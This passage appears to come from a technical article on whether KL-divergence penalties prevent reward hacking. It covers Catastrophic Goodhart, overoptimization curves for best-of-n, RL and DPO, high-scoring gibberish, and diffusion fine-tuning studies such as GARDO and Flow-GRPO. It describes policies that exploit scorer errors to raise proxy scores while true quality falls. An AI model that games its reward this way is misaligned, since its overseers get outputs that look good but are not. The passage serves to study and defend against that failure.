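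"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average. Suppose that chance is 1/t³ under the starting model and c is 10. The KL divergence is then about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and only about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the chance under the starting model were e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for either value of t.

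When true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the starting model can improve average quality only slightly, even though the heavy-tailed error can raise its score without limit. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and they note that a bounded score prevents this particular failure.

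If quality V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can provably raise average quality without limit. The reweighting factor exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the policy shifts towards high quality to the same degree whatever the error is.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language, one based on Pythia (1.4 billion weights) and the other Starling (7 billion). Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked normal for the Pythia model but were ambiguous for Starling.

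They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The penalty would therefore be effective against at least the errors that search found. Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish that scored far above GPT-5's answers on a newer reward model, so stronger searches might do better.

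The assumption of independence is harder to defend. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes errors only on outputs with a quality between −1 and 1, and those errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 6 is far more likely to have mediocre quality and a large error than to have a quality of 6. Choosing outputs with ever higher scores stops improving quality, even though quality and error both have light tails.

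### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used the labels to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

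The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d),
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

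Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n at the same level of improvement, and also at the same level of overoptimization. The risk at a given KL divergence therefore depends on the method.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy score was higher at any given divergence, but the gold score was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping training early would. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

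Newer methods avoid a separate reward model but show the same pattern. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the reweighting formula around:

r(x) = β × log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + a constant.

The policy's own probabilities then act as the reward, and training adjusts them so that preferred answers get higher rewards than rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing forum posts. They used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

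As β fell and the divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, performance often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a limited set of comparisons leaves the implied reward for other answers largely undetermined, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged.

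### Whether the penalty does more than delay

For diffusion models, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reached a conclusion close to that of Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, report the opposite. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with almost no change in measures of image quality. They found that training with a suitable penalty could match the reward of training without one while preserving quality. It took longer, so the penalty was not equivalent to stopping early. When they trained on PickScore without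 the penalty, quality did not fall, but the images became much less varied.

Under the reweighting formula, the best policy keeps the starting model's proportions among outputs with equal scores. The penalty therefore favours ordinary-looking images over strange ones if both can reach the top score, but no penalty will produce good images at that score if only strange images can reach it.

This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since both papers trained the same generator on GenEval. The starting models may have mattered, because staying close to a weaker generator would give less protection. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* turned off a standard technique that makes images follow their prompts more closely, and its generator scored only 20% on GenEval before training.

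Results from *GARDO* on the same generator help to separate delay from protection. One set of runs rewarded correctly written text, for 600 steps, and another rewarded GenEval, for 2,000. HPSv3, a newer scorer trained on human preferences, served as a check:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
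| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| *GARDO*'s method | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality but also kept the target score lower, so those runs may just have been at an earlier stage of optimization. *GARDO*'s method matched the scores of training without a penalty and lost much less quality, so most of the quality loss at these scores was avoidable.

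The method rewards variety and penalizes only about a tenth of the images, those that the target scorer ranks much higher than two other scorers do. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the extra scorers, which help identify where the target scorer is wrong. An ordinary KL penalty lacks this information because it depends only on the two models' probabilities.

Another variant measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from real data to the trained model. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists it as a way to stop a generator from forgetting kinds of images in the data. It penalizes new errors much less. Moving half the probability to the one-in-a-billion outputs gives a divergence of 9.7 nats in the usual direction, but only about ln 2, or 0.7 nats, in this one.

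### The cost to good but unusual outputs

A KL penalty suppresses rare good outputs as much as equally rare bad ones. An excellent plan with a starting probability of one in a billion also needs a score advantage of 20.7β to reach even odds. The critics' earlier complaint, stated precisely, is that a penalty strong enough to suppress the errors also suppresses the excellent plan, unless the scorer gives the plan a higher score.

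A weak penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings the best policy itself concentrates on a narrow set of outputs. When the penalty weight β is small, slight differences in score dominate. With β = 0.01, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's probability relative to a rival's by about 22,000. When two correct answers get the same score, the one that was rarer in the starting model stays rarer by the same ratio.

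*GARDO* includes a test of how much a penalty limits new abilities. The generator trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then had to draw ten or eleven:

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| *GARDO*'s method | 77% | 38% | 18% |

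The stronger penalty blocked most of the improvement on ten and eleven objects, while the weaker one blocked almost none of it but did hold back learning on the smaller numbers. How much the penalty limits learning therefore depends heavily on β, and a moderate penalty can allow outputs that the starting model almost never produced.

This is only partial evidence about guiding a generator towards things absent from its training data. The generator's original training images probably included groups of ten objects, and drawing ten is a small step from drawing nine. Guiding a diffusion model towards faces when its training data contained none, as has been proposed, would be a much harder test. There, p₀ might be so small for a good face that even a perfect scorer could not make up for it at any β strong enough to prevent reward hacking.

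*GARDO*'s method also loosens the penalty over time, by periodically replacing the starting model in the KL term with the current policy. This lets the generator keep improving, but the reweighting accumulates. If each round reaches its optimum, then after k rounds

p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(k × r(x)/β),

which is the same as dividing β by k. In the one-in-a-billion example, an advantage of Δ/β = 7 leaves bad outputs at about one in a million after the first round. After three rounds, they make up 57% of what the policy produces.
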